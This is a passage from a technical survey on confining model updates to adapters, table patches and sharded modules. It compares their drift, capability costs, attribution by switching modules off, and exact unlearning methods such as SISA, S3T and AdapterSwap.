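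### Sharing moves the interference into the table

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compared an N-gram table with LoRA on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model learned to produce the correct grammatical forms of words in seven languages, one after another. One version trained only the table, another trained a single LoRA adapter throughout, and a third trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the model.

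Wu measured how much each version altered the model's internal signals on mathematics and code prompts unrelated to the tasks. If $H$ contains the signals at some point in the model, the drift is

$$\frac{\lVert H_{\text{after}}-H_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert H_{\text{before}}\rVert},$$

so 100% means that the change is as large as the original signal. Just before the model chose its next token, training the table had caused a drift of 26% on mathematics and 15% on code. The figures were 64% and 35% for merged adapters and 97% and 39% for the shared adapter. With the table, drift reached this level after the first task and then stopped growing.

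But the table was worse at learning the tasks, and the tasks interfered with one another. By one measure, the loss on correct answers, the model forgot old tasks as badly as it did with the shared adapter. The tasks interfered because they share many slots, whereas unrelated prompts read few of the slots that a task changes. Forgetting correlated strongly with drift on the old tasks' own prompts (rank correlation 0.85), so an operator who checks only general abilities could miss the forgetting.

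Wu describes the changes as confined to reversible table rows, but they can be reversed only if the operator saved the old values. In the next paper, Wu calls the same write method irreversible.

### Delta N-gram: a patch over an untouched table

Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, keeps the original table $T^0$ unchanged and puts everything new into a patch $\Delta$. The model reads the sum:

$$T=T^0+\Delta$$

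The patch stores only the slots that have received new information. A patch for one long conversation of 13,000 to 25,000 tokens takes up 78 to 145 megabytes. The original table has about 51 billion parameters.

Each position in a text reads 16 slots, eight chosen by the last two tokens and eight by the last three. A small trained network, the writer, decides what to store in them. It takes the model's internal signals for a block of text and produces a target value $v$ and a gate $\beta$ between 0 and 1 for every position and slot. If the block reads slot $j$ a total of $n_j$ times, the new patch value is

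$$\Delta_j^{\text{new}}=\Delta_j+\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_a\beta_a\,(v_a-\Delta_j).$$

Suppose one number in the patch is 0.2 and the block reads its slot twice. One read has a target of 1.0 and a gate of 0.5, giving a move of 0.4. The other has a target of 0.6 and a gate of 0.25, giving a move of 0.1. The average move is 0.25, so the new value is 0.45. Adding the moves instead could overshoot badly. Twenty reads with the same target, each with a gate of 0.25, would move the slot five times the distance to the target.

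Once the writer is trained, writing this way needs no gradient calculations or labelled examples. The operator clears the patch to return to the original model, but an exact rollback also requires restoring the original code for reading the table. Wu's version of that code reads the patch at higher precision, because BF16 would round away most small changes, and its results with an empty patch are not bit-for-bit identical to the original's.

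### Sixteen facts kept, but only in the original wording

The best evidence that the method can store separate facts comes from a prototype with 0.6 billion weights and a new, initially empty table. Wu trained its writer on made-up facts about named entities and questions about them, then tested it on 16 pairs of new facts. After storing both facts in each pair, the model still answered all 16 questions about the first fact and 15 of the 16 about the second. When Wu wrote the same facts into the table by gradient descent, the model learned the second fact in every pair but kept the first in only two to four pairs. With an empty table, the model answered two questions correctly.

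When Wu reworded the questions but kept the entity's name, the score fell to 2 out of 16, the same as with an empty table. The model read written slots at only about 6% of positions in the reworded questions. Longer sequences of writes also caused losses. After 16 writes in a row, the model could answer 19 of 64 questions, although it had answered 46 of them just after storing the relevant fact.

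One experiment on the prototype resembles a withdrawal test. At an earlier stage of the writer's training, storing the second set of facts had made the model lose two facts from the first set. Wu restored the ten slots for the question's fixed wording, which every fact shared, to their values from before the second write. Both lost answers came back, but correct answers about the second set fell from 12 to 2 because the shared slots also held information that those facts needed. The experiment rolled back shared slots and didn't remove a single fact, but an operator removing one would face the same problem wherever its slots overlap with those of other facts.

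On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Wu trained the writer on ordinary text instead of questions. A patch that stored a news event helped the model predict later reports about that event. The model gave the correct next token about 7% more probability than with an empty patch, and about 2% more than with a patch from an unrelated report.

The patch did not help the model answer questions. After storing long conversations in the patch, the model answered every question about them with "No information available". On the seven language tasks, 35,000 writes slightly lowered accuracy, and the model could reproduce only 23% to 25% of the examples it had stored. Accuracy on earlier tasks hardly changed afterward, but this is weak evidence of retention because the model had learned so little from them.

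### Eight slots that almost every example used

The patch taught the model little about the seven tasks, but it changed the model's signals on unrelated prompts more than direct training of the table had. Average drift on mathematics and code was 32.8% with the patch, compared with 20.75% with direct training. Wu could look for the cause because every change was in a known slot.

All 128 mathematics prompts ended with the word "Solution", a colon and a line break. Training had never written to the eight slots for that three-token sequence, but it had written to the eight for the colon and line break alone. Every training example for the language tasks contained "Input" followed by the same colon and line break, so each of these eight slots had received 35,000 writes by the end of the seven tasks. Their patches were roughly 4 to 12 times as large as the original values beneath them.

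Wu cleared the patches in those eight slots and reran the mathematics prompts. The table includes a second version of the writer, which reads the existing patch before adding to it.

| State after seven tasks | Drift at layer 2 | Drift before the next token | Loss on mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty patch | 0% | 0% | 0.904 |
| Plain writer | 188.0% | 41.8% | 0.846 |
| Plain writer, eight slots cleared | 2.9% | 18.8% | 0.902 |
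| Memory-reading writer | 175.7% | 40.2% | 0.855 |
| Memory-reading writer, eight slots cleared | 3.3% | 27.1% | 0.901 |

Clearing the eight slots removed over 98% of the drift at layer 2, where the table feeds into the model. Some drift from other slots remained in later layers. The patches had also slightly lowered the model's loss on mathematics answers, and clearing them removed nearly all of that improvement. Wu suggests limiting the size of each patch relative to the original value, but has not tested how much of the benefit this would preserve.

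In this example, an overseer can use row-level records to trace a change in mathematics prompts to the punctuation of a language exercise. This would be much harder with a dense update.

### When a slot can be removed as if never written

The plain writer has a property that Wu calls row separability. If an operator clears any set of slots after the last write, the patch is the same as if those slots had never received a write.

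This follows from the writer's inputs. The writer processes new text using the original model with an empty patch, so its targets depend only on the text. The gate also reads the patch, but only the slot it is about to change. Information in one slot therefore never affects what the writer puts in another, so clearing slot A leaves no traces of A in slot B.

The memory-reading writer processes new text with the current patch in place, so it can use earlier reports to interpret a new one, for example to work out whom a pronoun refers to. But the contents of slot A can then influence the internal signals the writer uses to calculate slot B's value, and clearing A afterwards does not remove that influence from B. The last row of the table therefore describes a patch that the memory-reading writer might not have produced if the eight slots had been unavailable from the start.

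Even with the plain writer, the guarantee is limited because clearing a patch does not reset the system's count of writes to each slot. The gate uses this count, so an operator who continues writing after clearing a patch may get different results unless they also reset the count.

The guarantee also applies to slots rather than facts, so clearing a slot that two documents wrote to removes what both contributed. Row separability suggests a better way to withdraw one document, though Wu does not test it. The operator could leave unchanged the slots that the document never touched, and rebuild the others by starting from an empty patch and repeating the remaining writes in order. They would need to have saved the writer's original outputs, because processing the same text in a different batch changed the signals the writer works from by a median of 7.6%. Replay can also remove data from a dense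 model, but here it would be confined to the slots that the document used.

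## What confining an update to an adapter costs in capability

An adapter is easier to withdraw than a dense update, but that is little help if the adapter learns much less from the same data. Early comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning seemed to contradict one another, mostly because they differed in how much the models had to learn and how carefully the researchers chose the learning rate.

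### Early tests on code and mathematics

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained Llama-2-7B on either code or mathematics. Some runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and others used a much smaller set of questions with answers. They tested coding on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and mathematics on GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems. They tried many learning rates for each method, and LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256.

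| Training data | Size | Best score, LoRA at rank 256 | Best score, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Coding questions and answers | 73 million tokens | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Raw mathematical text | 15 billion tokens, partly repeated | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 103 million tokens | 63.4% | 64.2% |

When trained on raw code, LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. Lower ranks, which most engineers used, also fell behind on the coding questions. After four passes through the data, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%.

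The LoRA adapters usually damaged older abilities less than full fine-tuning did. After training on raw code, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science was 61.7% with the rank-256 adapter and 54.5% with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the rank-256 adapter and full fine-tuning caused about the same amount of forgetting. An adapter that learns less will tend to forget less, so Biderman and colleagues also compared forgetting at similar levels of learning. In that comparison, LoRA generally caused less forgetting when the training was on code, and full fine-tuning generally caused less when it was on mathematics.

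"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" suggests that low rank may be what holds LoRA back. Full fine-tuning on raw code changed the weights by matrices with ranks 10 to 100 times higher than a typical adapter's, even counting only the directions needed to account for 90% of the change. But the paper also notes that full fine-tuning may not arrive at a low-rank solution even where one exists.

### How much data an adapter can absorb

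*LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a more systematic comparison. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, including a mixture-of-experts model, on one dataset of instructions (Tulu3) and one of worked reasoning (OpenThoughts3). They varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate each time. They compared the models by loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

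High-rank adapters learned almost exactly as fast as full fine-tuning, though on a model with 1 billion weights, high-rank LoRA did better on one dataset and worse on the other. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. After that they still learned, but less from each example.

In RL on mathematics problems, even a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning. The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B for their first tests because Qwen models' earlier training had included data that improves their performance at mathematics. They then repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a larger and harder set of problems, and adapters of different ranks again progressed almost identically to full fine-tuning.

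This parity depends on several choices, including the batch size, which is the number of examples the training algorithm averages over before each change to the weights. On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as batches grew, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines attributes this to training a product of two matrices instead of the full weight matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the weakness mainly affects operators who want large batches to speed up training.

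Performance also depends on which matrices get an adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues originally adapted only attention matrices, and many engineers copied them. Thinking Machines found that a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feedforward matrices, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feedforward ones did not improve performance further.

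A possible explanation starts from how learning one example changes a model's answer to another. For small updates, the effect depends on how well the gradients of the two examples line up:

$$K(i,j)=g_i\cdot g_j$$

This product is a sum over all the weights that training can change. The feedforward matrices usually contribute most of the sum because they hold most of the weights. An adapter that leaves them out therefore learns differently from full fine-tuning, starting with the first step.

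LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Across 14 models, Thinking Machines estimated that LoRA's best rate was 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning, and perhaps 15 times in very short runs. Nobody has a good explanation for this ratio. One derivation predicts that it equals the model's width divided by twice LoRA's scaling constant, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and the constant of 32 used in these experiments.

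### What the reproductions found

Small-scale reproductions have mostly matched the original results. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide named after the original article, reports that a rank-1 adapter matched the rewards of full fine-tuning over 500 steps of RL on a 3-billion-weight model. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* reports parity in both supervised training and RL on a 4-billion-weight model, with a learning rate about ten times higher for the adapter. The AI company Baseten (2025) found the expected capacity limit when it trained models to write clinical notes. Adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above kept up.

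The largest study suggests that LoRA comes close to matching full fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on four datasets from Baseten's customers, using 5,000 examples each time. Full fine-tuning matched or beat LoRA's loss in all 72 comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. The adapters had rank 64, and higher ranks added almost nothing in further tests on two of the models.

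They found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, rather than ten times. The difference may come partly from their method. They tested rates about a factor of three apart, so the ratio is imprecise, and many of their runs were short. They also lowered the learning rate gradually during training, while Thinking Machines kept it constant. When they tried a constant rate with LoRA, their usual best rate did much worse, and a rate about a third as high did as well as it had when it was lowered gradually.

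A badly chosen learning rate can look like a limit on what LoRA can learn. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. At learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, averaged over 15 runs each. On validation data, LoRA scored 3.4 percentage points lower at its preset rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. The choice of learning rate could therefore explain most of the gap between the two methods.

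### Why rewards need so little room

Thinking Machines expected small adapters to be enough for RL because rewards supply very little information. In the kind of RL it used, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training then makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. The model produced the answer itself, so only the mark adds information about what the operator wants.

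A right-or-wrong mark carries one bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, and less otherwise. It carries about 0.47 bits if the model already solves the problem 90% of the time, and none if the model always fails.

In one of the experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems. A rank-1 adapter for the model has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research found that neural networks can store about two bits per parameter. That gives

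$$\underbrace{10{,}000\times 32\times 1}_{\text{bits from rewards}}=320{,}000\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{3{,}000{,}000\times 2}_{\text{bits the adapter can hold}}=6{,}000{,}000.$$

The adapter can hold almost 19 times as much information as the rewards could supply. The RL that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero changed weights across the whole network. It used about 5.3 million answers, so its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits of information. Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce the result.

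In supervised training, the model learns roughly one bit from each token of the example answers, so a thousand-token answer supplies about a thousand times as much information as one mark. This accounts for the large gap that Biderman and colleagues found on raw code. Their 20 billion tokens carried up to 20 billion bits, while a rank-256 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters and could store only about 1.3 billion bits.

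The estimate is less reliable when the amount of information in the training data is close to the adapter's capacity. The coding questions and answers contain at most about 73 million bits, and a rank-16 adapter should have room for about 80 million, yet rank 16 did much worse than full fine-tuning. The two-bit figure comes from very long training on artificial data, and an ordinary run may not store information that efficiently. An operator can use the arithmetic to rule out an adapter that is far too small, but still has to test to choose a rank.

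### Thirteen trained numbers

Some RL updates fit into far less than a rank-1 adapter. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes a matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_i v_iP_i\Big)V^{\mathsf T}$$

$U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the two strongest directions of the original matrix, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training sets only the numbers $v_i$, which several matrices can share. With 13 such numbers for all of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each controls the change to about 15 matrices, and the trained part of the update is 26 bytes.

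After RL on GSM8K, the model scored 91% with 13 trained numbers and 95% with 120. Supervised training did far worse at these sizes, reaching 83% and 84%. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in this experiment and 88.2% in a table of other results. Harder problems provide better evidence. After training on them, the model's average over six mathematics tests was as follows:

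| Trained parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% |

The GSM8K run involved about 90,000 marked answers, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can store at most 208 bits, so the higher score evidently didn't require most of the information the rewards could have supplied. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and mainly needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

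That explanation also limits how far the result applies to other updates. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, which may have been trained on similar problems before RL began. All the tests were in mathematics, and a tiny adapter could not store a month of news. But larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to get most of the benefit, so confining this kind of RL to an adapter may sacrifice less capability as models grow.

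RL on reasoning tasks is a good candidate for an isolated update because it can be done with small adapters. *Tina* (2025) describes using LoRA to teach a 1.5-billion-weight model to reason, so an operator can switch the reasoning behaviour on and off by adding or removing the adapter.

### Equal scores from different weights

Two models can do equally well on a new task but differ in how much they forgot. To look for the cause, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, used singular value decomposition to split each weight matrix into perpendicular directions, and compared these before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing directions. LoRA often added strong new directions unlike any of the originals, which they call intruder dimensions.

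A direction $y_j$ of the trained matrix is an intruder if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j,x_i)<\epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are the original directions and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. On a flat page, any line is within 45 degrees of one of two perpendicular axes, so nothing could be very new. A matrix with 4,096 directions leaves much more room. A direction that combines all of them equally has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

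In Llama-2-7B, intruders appeared among the ten strongest directions of LoRA-trained matrices at ranks up to 256. At rank 2,048, the mathematics model had none, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any. In RoBERTa, a smaller language model, the number of intruders correlated strongly with the amount of forgetting (rank correlation 0.97) but had no clear relation to accuracy on the new task. The correlation with forgetting was weaker in Llama-2-7B, at 0.59.

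Shuttleworth and colleagues tested whether the intruders caused the forgetting by weakening the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama model that had learned mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.1%. Weakening an original direction of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, but the comparison is not ideal because original directions hold what the model learned before. Weakening other parts of the update by the same amount would be a better control.

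LoRA still forgot less than full fine-tuning in most single-task tests, but not at high learning rates, which produced more intruder dimensions. A low scaling constant also led to more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, without changing accuracy on the new task. Thinking Machines judged whether LoRA matched full fine-tuning by loss and rewards on the new task, so its results do not show whether the matched models had forgotten equally.

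*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (Sawada and Goyal, 2026) offers a related explanation. It finds that adapters, especially high-rank ones, concentrate most of their change in far fewer directions than their rank allows, and proposes training them to spread the change more widely. Shuttleworth and colleagues had also measured this concentration, but found that it did not fully explain the differences in behaviour.

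An average score on the new task can also hide examples on which the adapter made the model worse. *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines small models learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning lowered the loss on every group of examples, while LoRA raised it on the examples that human annotators disagreed about most.

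### Making LoRA train like full fine-tuning

Part of LoRA's disadvantage may come from the training algorithm. When LoRA updates both of its small matrices at once, the full weight matrix changes differently than it would in full fine-tuning. The Adam optimizer also keeps running averages of past gradients for these small matrices. As the matrices change, the old averages no longer refer to the same directions in the full matrix.

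*LoFT* (Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) corrects both problems. It trains one small matrix at a time and converts the running averages whenever the other matrix changes. It then works out the step that full fine-tuning would take and keeps the closest version the adapter can represent. If the rank is high enough to represent any change, LoFT becomes identical to full fine-tuning. Otherwise it produces an ordinary low-rank adapter, which an operator can attach and remove.

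At rank 16, LoFT averaged 76.1% on eight common-sense tests with the original 7-billion-weight Llama, compared with 73.6% for LoRA. With the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, it averaged 85.6%, compared with 85.0% for LoRA. Tastan and colleagues also report a gain from 68.7% to 80.5% with Llama 2, but the LoRA model in that comparison had probably trained badly, since it scored 50.1% on a test of yes-or-no questions and did worse overall than the LoRA model based on the original Llama. LoFT used up to 26% more memory than LoRA, but a simplified version that performed almost as well used less than 6% more.

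*Learning Rate Matters*, a 2026 paper that discusses LoFT, is subtitled "Vanilla LoRA May Suffice for LLM Fine-tuning". That fits the small gain on Llama 3, where the ordinary adapter was already well trained.

### Updating again and again

To test the effect of repeated updates, Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA adapter into the model before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task, but performance on earlier tasks then fell faster with LoRA at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each merged adapter added its own intruder dimensions. The researchers conclude that operators should keep adapters separate instead of combining them.

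When a model is learning facts, the training examples can matter more than the form of the update. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model 20 invented facts one at a time, merging a new rank-16 adapter into the model after each. When the model trained repeatedly on a single statement of each fact, it could answer only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts after training on all 20. When it trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, such as paraphrases and questions, it answered 46%.

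In a second experiment, the model learned one fact and then ten others. It retained 44% to 48% accuracy on the first fact when it learned the other ten from varied examples, compared with 8% to 9% when it learned them from repeated statements. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. The later training data was also the main influence on retention in further tests with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

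O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues also tried keeping all 20 adapters active without merging them. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, accuracy was 44.4%, about the same as the 45.6% with merging. A penalty that pushed the adapters into different directions raised accuracy to only 46.7%, within the variation between runs. The adapters already overlapped by less than 1% without the penalty, so the penalty had little overlap to remove. Keeping adapters separate makes them easier to withdraw, but evidently does not stop them from interfering with each other when all are active.

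Poor retention also can't be relied on to remove a learned fact. In 54 cases where the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and could no longer answer any question about it, a median of 69% of the increase in the fact's probability remained.

### When an adapter is enough

An update confined to an adapter loses little capability when it consists of RL on mathematics, or supervised training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, provided the operator puts adapters on the feedforward matrices, chooses an adequate rank and tunes the learning rate separately for LoRA. The loss becomes large when the model must absorb billions of tokens of new text. In the weekly example, an adapter could probably hold a new answering style or a modest set of corrections, but perhaps not everything worth learning from a week of news. Sparse memory layers might suit some of that material better,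 since they caused less forgetting than LoRA in tests on new facts.

The capability lost by confining an update to an adapter is still unknown for RL on open-ended work such as creative writing or science, where the reward may not be a simple right-or-wrong mark. These experiments also don't test a model that has gone through a hundred successive adapter updates.

The largest model in any of these comparisons had 235 billion weights, of which about 22 billion were active for each token. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge tested it only briefly, with settings chosen on smaller models, and found that the average probabilities LoRA and full fine-tuning gave to correct tokens differed by less than 2%. Thinking Machines estimates that today's leading models have upwards of a trillion weights, more than four times as many. The evidence on forgetting comes from models with at most 8 billion weights,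 so it is a weaker guide than the evidence on learning to how much confining an update to an adapter would limit a frontier model's capability.

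## Tracing a behaviour to the data behind an update

In the weekly example, the operator knows that the unsafe security setting came from week two's data, but not which training examples caused it. To narrow this down, the operator can keep a record of what went into each module, or estimate after training how much each training example contributed.

### A record for every module

A useful record lists the source of the module's data, the date, the training recipe and the parent version, meaning the base model and any other modules active during training. With the data and the recipe, the operator can retrain the module without the suspect material. If a module is faulty, the operator can check the parent versions of later modules to see which ones may depend on it.

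*OriginBlame* (2026) works at a much finer scale, linking individual records and tokens in a training dataset to their sources. Operators have to record these links while building the dataset because they can't add them afterwards. The system also covers only the direct step from raw data to finished dataset. If a model rewrote forum posts into training examples, or an earlier update helped write the data for a later one, the operator would need further records to trace the data to its original sources.

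A record of an update's training data shows which data could have caused a behaviour, but it doesn't establish which data did. *DebugLM* (2026) tries to identify the actual source by training a model on source-tagged data, so that in a debugging mode it outputs the names of the datasets behind its answer. Because the model has to learn to do this, it can get a source wrong just as it can get a fact wrong. A log kept outside the model is not subject to these learned errors.

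### Switching one module off

Isolation allows a more direct test. The operator runs the same inputs with all the modules on, switches off one module, runs the inputs again with the same sampling settings, and records what changes. If $f$ is the share of answers that recommend the unsafe setting, the effect of module $i$ is

$$\text{effect}_i=f(\text{all modules})-f(\text{all modules except }i).$$

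If the share falls from 90% to 2% when week two's adapter is off, the adapter accounts for 88 percentage points.

The test can mislead when more than one module is involved. Suppose the unsafe advice appeared in a manual in week two and again in a forum archive in week four. Either week's adapter might be enough to produce it alone. Or the week-two adapter might add a product's name and the week-four adapter a bad rule about that product, so that the fault occurs only when both are present.

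| Adapters on | Unsafe answers if either is enough | Unsafe answers if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks two and four | 90% | 90% |
| Week two only | 90% | 0% |
| Week four only | 90% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

If either adapter alone is enough to produce the behaviour, switching off one changes nothing, so neither appears responsible. If both are needed, switching off either one removes the whole effect, so each appears responsible for all 90 points.

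Switching on each adapter alone exposes the first problem, because either one then produces the fault. To catch every such pair, the operator would also have to switch modules off two at a time. Five modules make only 10 pairs, but the 52 modules from a year of weekly updates make 1,326, and three modules could also share a fault.

Another approach uses the Shapley value from game theory, which *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) lists among the main ways to value training data. It takes the change each module makes when the operator adds it, and averages that change over every order in which the modules could be added. In both cases above, each adapter gets 45 points. This divides responsibility fairly but is a poor guide to repair, because removing one adapter would fix the fault completely in one case and not at all in the other.

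### Redundancy among six million articles

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, measured this kind of redundancy. They trained a 1-billion-weight model on Wikipedia and treated about 6 million articles as separate sources. Each feedforward layer had 500 neurons that every article used and a pool of 8,000 "sink" neurons. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title chose 100 sinks for each article. Facts found in only one article tend to collect in its sinks because other articles interfere with them less there. Facts found in many articles tend to collect in the shared neurons.

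The researchers then switched from an article's own sinks to those of the most similar article. The model mostly lost facts that only the original article contained, but kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same way, and could still infer some facts that only that article had stated.

This is what deletion should do, but it limits attribution. If an auditor switches off one article and sees no change, the model didn't need that article for the fact, but the article may still have taught it. Ghosal and colleagues propose using the switches for attribution but have not shown that the results are reliable.

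The sinks are also less separate than adapters. Two articles share 1.25 sinks on average, and about 75,000 articles use each sink. Blocking an article's set of sinks leaves the others usable. Permanently erasing the set, which the researchers also suggest, would slightly damage other articles each time. By simple arithmetic, erasing 100 articles would erase about 72% of the pool.

### Exact deletion by sharding

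Modules whose training data is known first attracted attention as a way to delete personal records. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. To delete a record, an operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it. SISA also divides each shard into slices, trains the model on them in order, and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. Retraining can therefore start from the checkpoint before the slice that contained the deleted record.

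This is exact deletion, because the resulting model is one that training without the record could have produced. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If $K$ requests fall at random on $S$ equal shards, the share of the data in affected shards is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac1S\right)^K.$$

With 20 shards, one deletion request affects 5% of the data, eight affect 34% and 60 affect 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore found little benefit from sharding beyond about three requests per shard.

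With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number images 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The share of images for which the correct answer was among the model's top five fell by about 19 points, because each model had seen too few examples of each kind of object.

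Starting from a pretrained model reduced this loss. When the researchers adapted an ImageNet model to another image set using ten shards, the loss on the same measure was under 1 point. An operator who attaches adapters to a capable base model is in a similar position.

Voting also hides the source of a behaviour. If 12 of 20 models vote for a wrong answer, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

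### Adapters in place of whole models

In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) replaced SISA's checkpoints with LoRA adapters in different layers. Their method, S3T, trains the adapter in the last layer on slice 1, then freezes it and trains the adapter in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and so on. To delete something from slice 3, the operator switches off every adapter whose training data included that slice, and doesn't have to retrain immediately.

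Deleting from slice 1 would switch off everything, so S3T trains several versions with the slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be

$$(1,2,3,4),\quad(4,1,2,3),\quad(3,4,1,2),\quad(2,3,4,1).$$

After a deletion from slice 1, the last version still has usable adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next deletion is from slice 3, the best remaining version has a usable adapter for only slice 2 or only slice 4, although nobody asked to delete anything from either. The operator also has to do four training runs at the start.

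On CIFAR-10, a small image-recognition task, S3T handled 1,000 deletions 2.8 times faster than SISA and 25 times faster than full retraining. Training slice by slice seemed to reduce accuracy very little. After instruction tuning, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 averaged 60.8% on eight language tests with S3T and 61.1% with ordinary training. The 13-billion-weight version averaged 63.5% with S3T and 63.4% with ordinary training. But these tests mostly measure what the base model already knew. Ordinary training raised the averages by only 2 to 2.4 points, so a loss on new knowledge would barely show in the scores.

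Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *AdapterSwap*, gave each of 21 websites its own adapter. A separate program compares a query with samples from each site and chooses an adapter to attach. To delete a document, the operator retrains that site's adapter without it, which took up to 80 times less computation than fine-tuning on the whole collection. Fleshman and colleagues tested four models, each with about 7 billion weights, by giving them the first half of a document and measuring perplexity on the rest:

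| Base model | Correct adapter | Automatically chosen adapter | How often the choice was correct | Correct adapter after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 2.9 | 4.2 | 77% | 13.4 |
| Gemma | 1.7 | 3.1 | 69% | 25.8 |
| Llama 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 81% | 11.9 |
| Mistral | 1.4 | 1.9 | 75% | 15.4 |

The rise in the last column shows that the models lost their detailed memory of the deleted documents. Attribution is simple when only one adapter is active, because a log of the program's choices identifies the website. Combining adapters worked badly. With the two best matches attached, perplexity was 14.4 for Falcon and 588 for Gemma. This version of the method therefore suits questions that one source can answer.

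*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) handles far more modules than earlier work, merging up to 2,500 separately fine-tuned models into one. It prepares each model using only that model's data and a random vector, so a deletion doesn't require preparing the others again. Deletion took up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods, and the method was 5% to 80% more accurate than naive merging. Those comparisons don't measure how much accuracy merging loses against training one model on all the data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, concludes that adapters reduce the overhead of sharding but don't remove its basic trade-off.

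### How much data to put in one module

If each document had its own module, an on-off test could identify the exact document behind a behaviour. But a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 6 megabytes, so a million of them would need 6 terabytes, 375 times as much as the model. The operator would also need a way to choose among them for every question. FlexOlmo's opt-out is near the other extreme, with one large module for a whole archive.

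The evidence that small modules are weak is less clear. Bourtoule and colleagues found that small shards hurt accuracy on new images. Fleshman and colleagues found that adapters trained on fewer documents had better perplexity, probably because they had more parameters per document. But they tested the adapters on their training documents, which rewarded memorization. A small module may memorize its documents well and still learn too little from them to answer a new kind of question.

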